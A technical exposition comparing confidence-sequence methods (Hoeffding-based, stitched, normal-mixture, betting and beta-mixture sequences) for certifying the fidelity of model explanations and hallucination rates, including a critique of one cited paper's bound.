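u(v) = √( (v + ρ) ln( (v + ρ) / (δ²ρ) ) )

and the half-width after n tests is u(n/4)/n. Half of the accounts have a positive λ and half a negative one, so a single total covers deviations in both directions and δ need not be split.

Stitching is a cruder version of the same idea. If an account starts with a share w of the capital and reaches 1/δ by itself, the sum S has crossed a line whose error probability is wδ. Stitching uses these lines separately, so it has to wait until a single account reaches 1/δ. A mixture adds the accounts together, and their total reaches 1/δ no later and usually sooner.

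The parameter ρ sets the sample size at which the interval is narrowest relative to 1/√n. For δ = 0.05 and n₀ planned tests, Howard and colleagues derive the best choice as ρ = v/8.21, or about n₀/33, so ρ is about 30 for 1,000 planned tests. For other values of δ, the best choice is ρ = n₀/(4(w − 1)), where w is the root above 1 of w − ln w = 1 + 2 ln(1/δ). The half-width at the planned size is ½√(w/n₀). With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 tests, this is 0.048, which is 12% wider than the fixed-n interval.

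The mixture loses much less precision than the line when the researcher plans for the wrong number of tests, especially too few. At δ = 0.05, Howard and colleagues give its half-width as about 3.0 standard errors of a fair coin at the planned size, 3.6 at a hundred times that size and 8.9 at a hundredth of the planned size. They therefore advise tuning to a low estimate of the number of tests. Tuning to 100 tests gives half-widths of 0.152 after 100 tests, 0.051 after 1,000 and 0.018 after 10,000. Tuning to 10,000 gives 0.015 after 10,000 tests, but 0.060 after 1,000 and a useless 0.447 after 100.

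The mixture eventually becomes wider than the stitched sequence, because its half-width shrinks more slowly, like √(ln n / n). With ρ tuned to 1,000 tests, however, the mixture is narrower from about 90 tests to about 100 million. Howard and colleagues argue that few real experiments last more than a hundred times as long as their earliest possible stopping point, so a rate that is better only in the limit rarely justifies a wider interval before then.

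They also show that exact mixture boundaries cannot be improved without stronger assumptions. For every such boundary, some sub-Gaussian process crosses it with probability arbitrarily close to δ, so no boundary that is lower everywhere keeps the guarantee for all sub-Gaussian processes. Improvement is still possible when the scores are known to satisfy more than Hoeffding's lemma, as scores in [0,1] do.

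### Adjusting λ along the way

Hoeffding's lemma holds for every λ, so the expected multiplier stays at or below 1 even if the gambler changes λ before each test in response to the scores so far. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call a rule of this kind a predictable plug-in. If λ_i is the value used for test i, the half-width after n tests is

( ln(2/δ) + Σλ_i²/8 ) / Σλ_i

and the interval is centred on a weighted average, in which score i has weight λ_i. A constant λ brings back the straight line. For the half-width to shrink to 0, λ_i has to fall towards 0, but slowly: if it falls like 1/i, the half-width shrinks only like 1/ln n. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest

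λ_i = √( 8 ln(2/δ) / (i ln(i + 1)) ), or 1 if that is smaller

which makes the half-width shrink at nearly the same rate as the normal mixture's.

With δ = 0.05, the first 11 tests get λ = 1 and the thousandth gets 0.065. Each of the first 11 scores therefore counts about 15 times as much as the thousandth, and the same scores in a different order would produce a different interval. This dependence on order is awkward in a certificate, and the sequence is no narrower than a normal mixture tuned to 100 tests. Both have a half-width of 0.152 after 100 tests, but after 1,000 the sequence's is 0.061 and the mixture's is 0.051. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas say that plug-ins are least interesting for Hoeffding's bound, because the mixture already has a closed form. Their method becomes valuable when the best λ depends on something the researcher can estimate during testing, such as the variance of the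 scores.

### The half-widths side by side

The table gives the half-width of each construction for scores in [0,1] and δ = 0.05. The line and the normal mixture are tuned to 1,000 tests.

| Construction | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-n interval (valid at one planned size) | 0.136 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| Error spending | 0.259 | 0.095 | 0.034 |
| Straight line | 0.236 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
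| Stitched | 0.200 | 0.065 | 0.021 |
| Normal mixture | 0.191 | 0.048 | 0.016 |
| Predictable plug-in | 0.152 | 0.061 | 0.025 |

Error spending is the easiest method to explain and check, but it gives the widest interval in every column. Its half-width is 1.9 times the fixed-n half-width after 100 tests and 2.5 times after 10,000. The extra width is harmless to someone reading a certificate, because the interval is only wider than necessary, but the researcher needs more model runs to compensate.

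The line is useful despite its lack of long-run precision. When both are tuned to 1,000 tests, the line is narrower than the normal mixture from about 320 tests to about 2,800. It is therefore close to the best Hoeffding sequence for a researcher who knows roughly how many tests they will run and only wants to be free to stop somewhat earlier or later. There is no reason to prefer the fixed-n interval to a line tuned to the same n. The normal mixture is safer if the range of plausible sample sizes spans a factor of ten or more in either direction.

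The plug-in's narrow interval after 100 tests is weak evidence in its favour, because the mixture in the table is tuned to 1,000 tests. No Hoeffding sequence in the table is narrowest in all three columns. Howard and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off, in which tightening a boundary at some sample sizes loosens it at others. A researcher should not compute several sequences and report the narrowest, because each has its own probability δ of missing θ. By the union bound, the narrowest of five could miss with probability up to 5δ.

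Within a single sequence, however, the researcher may report the intersection of all the intervals so far, because if every interval contains θ, so does their intersection. The reported lower end is then the highest so far, and it never falls when the average dips. Howard and colleagues point out that the intersection can become empty. If the expected score is constant, this happens with probability at most δ, so an empty intersection suggests that the expected score has drifted during the evaluation. They prefer not to intersect the intervals when drift is possible.

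### A formula that looks right

The stitched half-width has several constants that look like technicalities, and it is easy to lose one that matters. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a language model answers a given question reliably enough. The procedure samples answers to the same question one at a time, an automatic checker scores each as valid (0) or invalid (1), and sampling stops when the interval for the rate of invalid answers lies entirely on one side of a chosen limit. The half-width is

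√( ln( 2 log₂(2n) / δ ) / (2n) )

Mohandas calls this a stitched Hoeffding bound and states that it holds for all n simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The same formula appears in the algorithm and in the appendix that justifies it.

This half-width lacks the factor of 1.015 and the constant 3.11 in the correct stitched formula, and its log₂(2n) has no exponent. The missing exponent matters most, because without it the half-width in effect gives epoch k an error probability of δ/(k + 1), and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. The first two epochs already account for 1.5δ. For δ = 0.05, the error probabilities of the first 17 epochs, which run to test 131,071, add up to 0.17. The condition on h in Howard and colleagues' theorem therefore fails, so the theorem does not support the claim.

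A failed proof does not show that the claim is false, since the union bound is wasteful and the intervals might still hold for some other reason. Kolmogorov's integral test, a sharper form of the law of the iterated logarithm, settles the matter. Suppose that an interval extends φ(n) standard errors on either side of the average of n fair coin flips, where φ is an increasing function. The interval misses the true mean infinitely often if the integral

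∫ ( φ(x)/x ) exp(−φ(x)²/2) dx

is infinite when taken over all large x, and only finitely often if it is finite. A fair coin has a standard error of 1/(2√n), so here φ(n)² = 2 ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) and the exponential factor equals δ/(2 log₂(2x)). Since φ keeps growing, the integrand is eventually larger than a constant times 1/(x ln x). The integral of 1/(x ln x) is ln ln x, which grows without limit. The probability that all the intervals contain the true mean is therefore 0, where the paper claims at least 1 − δ. Raising log₂(2n) to the power 1.4 changes the integrand enough to make the integral finite.

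At realistic sample sizes the error does much less harm. Mohandas uses δ = 0.05 and at most 40 samples per question. With a fair coin, the interval cannot miss before the eleventh flip, and it misses in 0.46% of all possible sequences of 40 flips. For larger samples, treating the running sum as Brownian motion gives an approximate chance of a miss of between 2% and 3% by 100,000 flips, and below 5% after a billion. The formula is therefore probably safe in practice for coin-like scores, but that conclusion depends on these separate calculations. A researcher who has such a formula and a fixed maximum number of tests can also use what Howard and colleagues call inverted stitching, which computes an upper limit on the chance of crossing a given concave boundary within a finite range.

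The main experiment cannot have used the printed formula unless its settings differed from those stated. The limit on the rate of invalid answers is 0.4, and a question passes when the upper end of the interval is at or below it. Even if every answer is valid, the upper end can't be lower than the half-width, which by the printed formula is 0.407 after 16 samples and 0.395 after 17. No question could therefore pass before the seventeenth sample, yet Mohandas reports that all the easy questions passed, after 9.3 samples on average. Even the ordinary fixed-n interval would need at least 12.

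With a maximum of 40 samples, a straight line tuned to 20 is a valid alternative to the printed formula and is narrower at every sample size from 7 to 40. Its half-width is 0.304 after 20 samples and 0.228 after 40, compared with 0.366 and 0.263 for the printed formula. Before the seventh sample, the printed formula is too wide to decide any question, so using the line instead would have lost nothing.

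## How conservative Hoeffding sequences are, and why

One of the "small" models in Asiaee's digit experiments kept all 512 units of the layer, so it was identical to the original network and never disagreed with it. Certifying a fidelity of 0.90 at δ = 0.05 with the error-spending sequence still took 889 tests. Because the scores had no randomness, this is the first sample size at which the half-width is no more than 0.10.

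Far fewer tests could have been enough. If a model agrees with the original exactly 90% of the time, the probability that it agrees on 28 tests in a row is 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, and the probability that it agrees on 29 in a row is 4.7%. So 29 is the fewest straight agreements after which a method can certify a model and still keep its 5% guarantee. The table shows how many straight agreements other methods need.

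| Method | Agreements needed to certify 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Error spending | 889 |
| Normal mixture, tuned to 1,000 tests | 262 |
| Straight line for the lower bound only, tuned to 150 tests | 150 |
| Lower limit for 0/1 scores | 29 |

The first three methods are all Hoeffding sequences. The drop from 889 to 150 tests comes mostly from a more efficient way of staying valid at every sample size, and partly from giving up the upper bound. A fixed-n Hoeffding bound on the same side would also need 150 tests, so staying valid at every sample size requires no extra tests at that point. The drop from 150 to 29 comes from taking into account how little the scores vary, which Hoeffding's inequality does not do. Both causes are called conservativeness, but they have different remedies. In this example, each multiplies the number of tests by a factor between five and six, and together they multiply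 it by 31.

### The price of validity at every sample size

Some extra width is unavoidable. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an interval for coin flips that extends a fixed number of standard errors from the running average will eventually miss the true mean. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to a broad class of fixed-n intervals. The paper is about using simulation to bound the probability that a partly random system reaches some goal. Its result covers any fixed-n interval that contains the running average and whose greatest width shrinks in proportion to √(ln(1/δ)/n). For small enough δ, there is always a true mean for which the probability that every interval in the series is correct is 0. The paper includes in this class the exact binomial interval of Clopper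 and Pearson and the empirical Bernstein interval, which estimates the variance from the data. So a researcher who adjusts the interval for the variance still has to correct for repeated looks at the data.

The unavoidable part of the extra width is fairly small. For fair coin flips at δ = 0.05, a normal mixture at the sample size it was planned for extends 3.0 standard errors either side of the average, compared with 2.7 for the fixed-n Hoeffding interval and 1.96 for the normal approximation. According to Howard and colleagues, guaranteeing validity at every sample size, without any approximation, less than doubles the width of the normal interval. One of their mixtures stays within that factor over five orders of magnitude in sample size. The error-spending sequence extends 6.0 standard errors after 1,000 tests and 6.7 after 10,000.

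Half-widths shrink with the square root of the sample size, so squaring these ratios shows how many times more tests each method needs. To match the fixed-n Hoeffding interval from 1,000 tests, a well-tuned normal mixture needs about 25% more tests. Error spending needs more than five times as many, because the share of the error probability it gives each successive test also keeps shrinking.

At δ = 0.05, the error-spending sequence uses 97% of its error probability on the first 20 tests. Its half-width is still above 0.5 during those tests, so no interval for a fair coin can miss the true mean of 0.5. The chance that any later interval misses is therefore at most 0.15%, and a researcher who asked for a 5% risk needs more model runs than that risk requires.

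Dividing the error probability differently among the looks would not help much. Asiaee's shares fall like 1/n². Shares that fall like 1/n^a, with a chosen to give the narrowest interval at 1,000 tests, would reduce the half-width there from 0.095 to 0.082, still far above the mixture's 0.048. Kueffner and colleagues show that with shares of this type, the width shrinks like √(ln n / n) when the researcher looks after every test. It shrinks at the best possible rate, √(ln ln n / n), when the gaps between looks grow exponentially, but the researcher must then wait a long time between looks.

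Some schedules are much worse. Suppose a researcher looks after every 100 tests and gives each look half the error probability of the one before. The total is still at most δ, so the guarantee holds. At look k, however, the half-width is

√( (ln(2/δ) + k ln 2) / (200k) )

which never falls below √(ln 2 / 200), or 0.059, however many tests follow. An explanation with a true fidelity of 0.95 would almost certainly never get a certificate for 0.90. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this happens with every exponential schedule on evenly spaced looks. The danger is real in their field: most of the earlier procedures they reviewed reused the whole of δ at every look, and the one that divided it correctly did so exponentially.

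A better construction can remove the waste, but improving on the normal mixture at every sample size requires information about the scores that Hoeffding's lemma does not use.

### Every score treated as a fair coin

Hoeffding's lemma loses information in two steps. For a score X in [0,1] with mean m, it first replaces the score with a 0/1 variable that has the same mean:

E[exp(λ(X − m))] ≤ (1 − m) exp(−λm) + m exp(λ(1 − m))

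This step is exact when the scores are 0 or 1, as in the swap test. For scores in between, such as patching recoveries, it overstates the variance, because a 0/1 score has the largest variance of any score in [0,1] with the same mean m. The second step replaces the right-hand side with exp(λ²/8), which doesn't depend on m. This treats every 0/1 score as if it had the variance of a fair coin, 1/4. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper inequality that uses only the first step.

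A 0/1 score with mean 0.99 has a variance of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than a fair coin's variance of 1/4. Its standard deviation is about five times smaller, so after many tests a Hoeffding interval is about five times as wide as one that uses the true variance, and it needs about 25 times as many tests to reach a given width.

The penalty is smaller when the task is to certify a threshold. Let R be the true disagreement rate in a swap test and R₀ the largest rate the certificate allows, so R₀ = 0.10 for a fidelity of 0.90. A gambler who bets against R₀ must reach capital of 1/δ to reject it. With Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by λg − λ²/8 per test, where g = R₀ − R. The best choice, λ = 4g, gives growth of 2g² per test, so the gambler needs about ln(1/δ)/(2g²) tests.

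With 0/1 scores and a known R, the gambler can do better by multiplying the capital by R/R₀ after each disagreement and by (1 − R)/(1 − R₀) after each agreement. This is a fair game if the disagreement rate is R₀. If the rate is R, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by

kl(R, R₀) = R ln(R/R₀) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − R₀))

per test. This quantity is the relative entropy between two 0/1 variables, the same measure as the KL divergence. The gambler now needs about ln(1/δ)/kl(R, R₀) tests. Dividing one number of tests by the other gives the price of ignoring the variance:

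price = kl(R, R₀) / (2(R₀ − R)²)

Pinsker's inequality says that this is never less than 1. The reason is visible if one writes the relative entropy as the integral of (t − R)/(t(1 − t)) over all rates t from R to R₀. Dividing by 2(R₀ − R)² turns the integral into a weighted average of

(1/4) / (t(1 − t))

with weights proportional to t − R. Each term is the factor by which 1/4 overstates the variance of a 0/1 variable with rate t. None of these factors is below 1, so neither is their average.

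The table gives the price for four cases, along with approximate numbers of tests at δ = 0.05.

| True rate R | Largest allowed rate R₀ | Tests with Hoeffding's lemma | Tests with relative entropy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 599 | 598 | 1.0 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 3,745 | 1,264 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 185 | 42 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 936 | 121 | 7.7 |

The weights in the average are largest near R₀, so the factor by which Hoeffding's lemma increases the required sample size depends more on the threshold than on how good the explanation is. For a fidelity threshold of 0.90, the factor ranges from 2.8, when the true fidelity is just above 0.90, to 5.3, when the explanation never fails. For a threshold of 0.95, the range is 5.3 to 10.3. Hoeffding's lemma is therefore least efficient for the strict thresholds that make a certificate impressive, and it requires almost no extra samples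 when a researcher wants to show that a disagreement rate is below one half.

The Hoeffding column assumes the best λ, and the relative-entropy column assumes the gambler knows R in advance. A real method has to learn R from the scores or spread its bets over many values. The gap between the columns measures what a perfect remedy for variance blindness would save. It excludes any waste from keeping a sequence valid at all sample sizes.

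### Lower limits on width

No method, however clever, can beat the relative-entropy column on average. Suppose a method certifies that the rate is below R₀, always does so eventually when the true rate is R, and has at most a probability δ of ever doing so when the rate is R₀. Let N be the number of tests it takes, and L the capital at that point of the gambler who knows R. L is also the probability of the observed scores under rate R divided by their probability under rate R₀. The probability of a false certificate is therefore the expected value of 1/L under rate R. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least exp(−E[ln L]), and E[ln L] is kl(R, R₀) times the expected value of N. For the false-certificate probability to be at most δ, it must be true that

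E[N] ≥ ln(1/δ) / kl(R, R₀)

*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* uses an argument of this type to prove a limit on how narrow confidence sequences can be. Every sequence is narrower at some sample sizes by being wider at others, so the paper compares sequences by their effective width after n tests, roughly the smallest width a method reaches within n tests on average. This width must be large enough that the relative entropy between the true distribution and some distribution with a mean that far away is at least about ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.05, the exact figure is 2.65/n.

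After 1,000 tests, the limit on the full width, from the lower end to the upper, is 0.036 for fair coin flips and 0.009 for a disagreement rate of 0.01. The normal mixture tuned to 1,000 tests has a full width of 0.096 in both cases, which is less than three times the limit for the coin flips but more than ten times the limit for the rare disagreements. The limits are somewhat optimistic, because even the ordinary normal interval, which is valid at only one sample size, has a full width of 0.062 for 1,000 coin flips.

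### A test of coverage

Asiaee checked the guarantees by simulation on one small model of the digit network, running 500 evaluations of 2,000 samples for each combination of three sampling protocols and three confidence levels. In the first protocol, the sampler drew tests independently from the declared distributions. In the second, it favoured some interventions and weighted the scores to compensate. The third was aggressive peeking, in which the evaluator checked the interval after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. For each run, Asiaee recorded whether the interval at the stopping time contained the true disagreement rate, estimated from a separate run of 100,000 samples.

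The Hoeffding intervals contained it in every run of all nine combinations. The betting sequence, which adapts to the variance of the scores, gave these results:

| Protocol | Nominal 0.99 | Nominal 0.95 | Nominal 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Adaptive sampling | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Aggressive peeking | 0.992 | 0.966 | 0.930 |

Even if the true miss rate were 0.6%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing a coverage of 1.000 in 500 runs. But 0.6% is far below the 10% that the lowest confidence level allows, so the result confirms that the Hoeffding intervals were wider than they had to be. It doesn't show how much wider, since an interval from 0 to 1 would also have a coverage of 1.000. It also doesn't show how much of the extra width comes from requiring validity at all times and how much comes from ignoring the variance.

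Perfect coverage in 500 runs is also weak evidence that the sequence is correct, and the reason to trust it is its proof. Even with fair coin flips, the error-spending sequence at δ = 0.05 misses in at most 0.15% of runs, so fewer than one miss is expected in 500. The fixed-n Hoeffding interval, which is invalid under peeking, could have done just as well. If the disagreement rate was around 0.01, that interval at 2,000 tests extends more than 13 true standard errors from the average, so it would almost certainly have had perfect coverage too.

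The betting results are more informative because their miss counts come closer to the limit. At the 0.90 level, misses rose from 2 in 500 runs with independent draws to 35 with aggressive peeking, while the guarantee allows an average of 50. The stopping rule probably explains the increase. If the value chosen beforehand was the true rate, each aggressive-peeking run stopped at its first miss, before later scores could correct it, whereas the other protocols counted only the misses that remained at the end. The estimated true rate has a standard error of at most 0.0016, which is negligible next to the Hoeffding half-width of 0.070 at 2,000 tests but could have changed whether a few of the narrower betting intervals counted as misses.

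### What the extra width buys

The simplest way to use the variance is to estimate it from the scores and put the estimate into the formula, but this can break the guarantee. An explanation with a true fidelity of 0.99 passes all of its first 30 swap tests 74% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and the normal interval shrinks to the single point 1, which excludes the true value. Howard and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, a normal mixture with the estimated variance in place of 1/4, in 1,000 simulations of 100,000 observations each. The error rate stayed under control for fair coin flips, but not for 0/1 observations with mean 0.01. The Hoeffding version remained valid there but was far too wide.

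Methods that properly account for uncertainty in the variance can give wider intervals than Hoeffding's in small samples. The near-optimality paper quotes a fixed-n empirical Bernstein interval from Maurer and Pontil (2009). One term of its half-width doesn't depend on the variance, and for 50 tests and δ = 0.05 that term alone is 0.209, which is more than the entire half-width of the fixed-n Hoeffding interval, 0.192. For large samples, the empirical Bernstein interval is narrower if the standard deviation is below about 0.46. For 0/1 scores, this means a mean outside the range from 0.30 to 0.70, and fidelity scores good enough to certify are well outside that range.

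Hoeffding sequences are valid for every distribution on [0,1]. This is an advantage over normal approximations but not over betting sequences, for which Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove the same guarantee.

Hoeffding sequences are distinctive because their width is known before the first test. An unusual run of scores can move the interval but can't make it narrower. A researcher can state in advance how precise the result will be after any number of tests, and a reader can check the interval using only the average, the number of tests and the formula.

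This predictability also means that a researcher who only wants a given precision does not need a confidence sequence. Asiaee's general algorithm stops once the half-width reaches a target. With a Hoeffding half-width, the sample size at which this happens can be calculated beforehand, so it does not depend on the data. For a target of 0.05 with independent draws and δ = 0.05, the error-spending sequence takes 4,172 tests. The fixed-n interval takes 738, and a researcher can use it if they are sure not to stop for any other reason.

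## Tighter sequences for the same scores

An evaluator who knew how often an explanation disagrees with the network would need far fewer tests than one who relies on Hoeffding's lemma. Evaluators don't know this rate in advance, but several methods estimate it from the scores as they arrive and keep the guarantee at every sample size.

### Betting on the scores directly

A Hoeffding sequence multiplies the gambler's capital by an exponential factor that makes the game slightly worse than fair. A betting sequence removes this handicap. For scores B₁, B₂, … in [0,1] and a candidate mean m, the capital after n tests is

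K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(B₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(B_n − m))

where λ_t is the bet on test t, which the gambler chooses before seeing B_t. If m is the true mean, B_t − m has expected value 0, so the expected multiplier is exactly 1 for any bet. The capital cannot go negative as long as λ_t stays between −1/(1 − m) and 1/m. It is then a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, so Ville's inequality applies, and the evaluator rejects m once the capital reaches 1/δ.

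Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume only that the scores lie in [0,1] and that each has expected value m given the earlier ones. They prove that under these assumptions every nonnegative martingale starting at 1 has this form, so the methods differ only in how they choose the bets.

In a swap test where B_t is 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, a negative λ is a bet on agreement. If m = 0.10 and λ = −1/2, the multiplier is 1.05 for an agreement and 0.55 for a disagreement, the same as for the gambler who bet 45% of their capital against the sceptic.

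### One update of the bet

Asiaee chooses bets by the Online Newton Step, a rule from machine learning that adjusts the bet after every score:

g_t = (B_t − m) / (1 + λ_t(B_t − m))

A_t = A_{t−1} + g_t²

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + 2.22 g_t / A_t, limited to the range from −1/2 to 1/2

The rule starts with λ₁ = 0 and A₀ = 1. g_t is the derivative of the logarithm of the capital with respect to the bet, so the rule moves the bet in the direction that would have increased the capital. A_t makes the steps smaller as evidence accumulates.

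The first bet is 0, so the capital stays at 1 after the first test. If the models agree on that test, g₁ is −0.1 and A₁ is 1.01, and the next bet is −0.22/1.01, or about −0.22. A second agreement multiplies the capital by 1.022 and moves the bet to −0.43. A third multiplies it by 1.043 and would move the bet to −0.64, but the cap keeps it at −0.5. Every later agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05.

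If the capital grew by a factor of 1.05 per test from the start, it would reach 20 after 62 agreements. The first three bets are smaller, which raises the number to 64, matching what Asiaee reports for the "small" model that was identical to the original network. For a fidelity of 0.95, each agreement increases the capital by at most 2.5%, and the same recursion gives 125 tests, which also matches the reported figure.

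A disagreement sets the gambler back by more than the 45% loss alone. Suppose the first 30 tests are agreements and test 31 is a disagreement. The rule then moves the bet from −0.5 to +0.42, so the gambler now loses money on agreements and needs 17 of them to get back to −0.5. With no further disagreements, the capital reaches 20 at test 93 instead of test 64. About 13 of the 29 extra tests make up for the loss itself, and the rest make up for the weaker bets that follow.

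An evaluator who only wants the certificate can avoid part of this delay by playing a single game, against 0.10, and never betting on disagreement. The expected multiplier is then at most 1 for every true rate of 0.10 or more, so the game is valid against all of those rates. In the same example, the evaluator can certify at test 82.

### What the cap costs

Without a cap, the largest bet on agreement is −1/0.9. Each agreement then multiplies the capital by 1/0.9, so the capital reaches 20 after 29 agreements in a row. No valid method can accept after fewer. But the first disagreement reduces the capital to zero, where it stays.

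The best constant bet lies between these extremes. For 0/1 scores with a true disagreement rate R, the best bet is (R − m)/(m(1 − m)). With R = 0.01 and m = 0.10 this equals −1, so an agreement multiplies the capital by 1.1 and a disagreement multiplies it by 0.1. A gambler who knows the true rate would make this bet and need about 42 tests. With the bet capped at −1/2, the same explanation needs about 71 tests. For m = 0.10, the cap binds whenever the true rate is below 0.055, so it slows certification most for the best explanations.

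Waudby-Smith and Ramdas limit the share of capital at risk instead, to one half or three quarters. At three quarters, 38 straight agreements would be enough if the gambler bets only on agreement, and a disagreement would leave a quarter of the capital. Their recommended method, the hedged capital process, divides the initial capital between two gamblers, one betting that the mean is above m and one that it is below. Before any cap, the size of both bets is

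√( 2 ln(2/δ) / (σ̂² t ln(t + 1)) )

where σ̂² is an estimate of the variance from the earlier scores. It starts at 1/4, the largest possible value, so the gamblers bet more once they have seen that the scores vary little. If the estimate is poor, the bets are badly sized but the game is still fair, so the guarantee holds.

The bets take little time to compute. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas timed several betting rules on a laptop for 1,000 coin flips and 1,000 candidate means. The hedged process took 0.25 seconds, the Online Newton Step took 12 seconds, and the slowest rule took just over three minutes.

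More importantly, the hedged process always leaves an unbroken interval of candidates if it rejects m when either gambler's share reaches 1/δ. The Online Newton Step does not guarantee this, because its bets depend on m in a more complicated way. Asiaee finds the ends of the interval by bisection, which assumes that there are no gaps. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas constructed an example with a gap for a related rule but had to search for it, so the risk of a gap is probably small. The single game against 0.10 avoids this risk.

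### When betting is never wider than Hoeffding

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show in an appendix that any Hoeffding game has a betting game that does at least as well. For a Hoeffding game with parameter λ and candidate m, the matching bet is

γ = exp(−mλ − λ²/8) × (exp(λ) − 1)

and for every score x in [0,1]

exp(λ(x − m) − λ²/8) ≤ 1 + γ(x − m)

The left-hand side is a convex function of x, so between 0 and 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its end points. At x = m, the height of that line is the expected Hoeffding multiplier for a 0/1 score with mean m, which is at most 1 by Hoeffding's lemma. The right-hand side is a parallel line with height exactly 1 at x = m, so it is never below the first line, and the inequality holds for every x between 0 and 1.

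The paper adds a condition to keep the betting capital from becoming negative. According to the paper, γ is small enough whenever λ lies between −0.45 and 0.45, which for a fixed-n interval means n ≥ 40 ln(2/δ), or 148 tests at δ = 0.05. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the inequality puts the betting multiplier at or above Hoeffding's, which is an exponential and therefore always positive. The result therefore holds at every sample size.

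The guarantee also holds for boundaries other than the straight line. Since the inequality applies to each multiplier separately, it still holds when the gambler changes λ between tests or averages over many values of λ. For example, the normal mixture has a betting version that is never wider. But the guarantee covers only matched bets, so the Online Newton Step and the hedged process may not be narrower on every set of scores.

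Matched bets alone gain little, because they are as cautious as Hoeffding's. With the λ of 0.172 that suits 1,000 tests, a Hoeffding gambler betting only on agreement needs 223 straight agreements to reject a disagreement rate of 0.10, compared with 189 for the matched bet. Most of the improvement from 189 to 64 comes from betting more when the scores vary little.

### Empirical Bernstein sequences

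An evaluator who wants a formula instead of a set of games can use the empirical Bernstein sequence of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. Its centre is the average of the scores weighted by λ_i, and its half-width after n tests is

( ln(2/δ) + Σ (X_i − μ̂_{i−1})² × (−ln(1 − λ_i) − λ_i) ) / Σ λ_i

where μ̂_{i−1} is an estimate of the mean from the scores before test i. The Hoeffding version has λ_i²/8 in place of each term of the first sum. For small λ_i, the new term is about (X_i − μ̂_{i−1})² λ_i²/2, so the squared error of the prediction takes the place of the worst-case variance of 1/4. The recommended λ_i is the same as in the hedged process, capped at 1/2 or 3/4.

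The proof starts from a fair bet. For any y between −1 and 1 and any λ from 0 up to but not including 1,

exp( λy − y²(−ln(1 − λ) − λ) ) ≤ 1 + λy

With y = X_i − μ̂_{i−1}, the right-hand side has expected value 1 + λ(θ − μ̂_{i−1}), which is at most exp(λ(θ − μ̂_{i−1})). Dividing both sides by this exponential replaces μ̂_{i−1} with θ in the first term on the left but leaves the squared error unchanged. The left side is then a multiplier with an expected value of at most 1, as Ville's inequality requires.

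For a sample size n fixed in advance, the λ_i can be tuned to n. If the scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the half-width multiplied by √n then approaches

σ √( 2 ln(2/δ) )

For fair coin flips, σ is 1/2 and the limit equals Hoeffding's half-width. For a disagreement rate of 0.01 and 1,000 tests, the limit suggests a half-width of 0.0085, compared with Hoeffding's 0.043, but achieving it would require bets of 0.86. With bets capped at 1/2, the half-width is closer to 0.011.

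A betting sequence is usually narrower, because the exponential bound loses some of the capital. The formula is simple and fast to compute. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found it over 500 times faster than an earlier empirical Bernstein sequence of similar width that needs a numerical search at every step.

### Counting disagreements

When every score is 0 or 1, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the variance, because the mean determines it. A gambler sets the multipliers from the true rate if it is known, and otherwise can use a guess p, which gives p/m for a disagreement and (1 − p)/(1 − m) for an agreement. Instead of choosing a single guess, the gambler can divide the initial capital over all values of p according to a beta distribution on [0,1]. Howard and colleagues derived a confidence sequence this way.

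If the gambler divides the capital evenly, the total after n tests with s disagreements reaches 1/δ exactly when

C(n, s) mˢ (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ˢ ≤ δ / (n + 1)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s tests out of n. The left-hand side is the binomial probability of exactly s disagreements if the rate is m. So the evaluator rejects a rate once the observed count has a probability of at most δ/(n + 1) under it. A reader can check this in a spreadsheet from two numbers, and the order of the scores doesn't matter.

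The rule also leads to a relative-entropy bound. The binomial probability is at most exp(−n kl(s/n, m)), so it is also valid to reject m when

n × kl(s/n, m) ≥ ln( (n + 1)/δ )

With 10 disagreements in 1,000 tests, this bound certifies a fidelity of 0.969 at δ = 0.05, and the binomial rule certifies 0.972. A normal mixture tuned to 1,000 tests certifies only 0.942.

Dividing the capital evenly wastes most of it on rates above 0.10. An evaluator who expects a very good explanation can instead use a beta distribution with most of its weight near 0, such as Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 0.01. The guarantee is the same, but certification takes longer if the true rate is close to 0.10. The table compares the methods when there are no disagreements.

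| Method | Agreements needed to certify 0.90 | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical Bernstein, bets capped at 1/2 | 76 | All scores, in order |
| Beta mixture, capital divided evenly | 69 | Two counts |
| Online Newton Step, bets capped at 1/2 | 64 | All scores, in order |
| Constant bet of −1/2 | 62 | Two counts |
| Beta mixture with mean 0.01 | 32 | Two counts |
| Lower limit for any method | 29 | |

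The beta mixture remains valid for scores between 0 and 1, such as patching recoveries, if the sum of the scores replaces the count, but it treats each score like a coin flip. Suppose every recovery is exactly 0.97 and the threshold is 0.90. Even with the best choice of p, certification takes 82 tests. A gambler who bets on high recovery with the largest allowed λ, 1/0.9, multiplies the capital by 0.97/0.90 on each test and needs only 40. If λ is capped at 1/2, the gambler needs 88, so betting takes fewer tests for such scores only when the cap is high enough.

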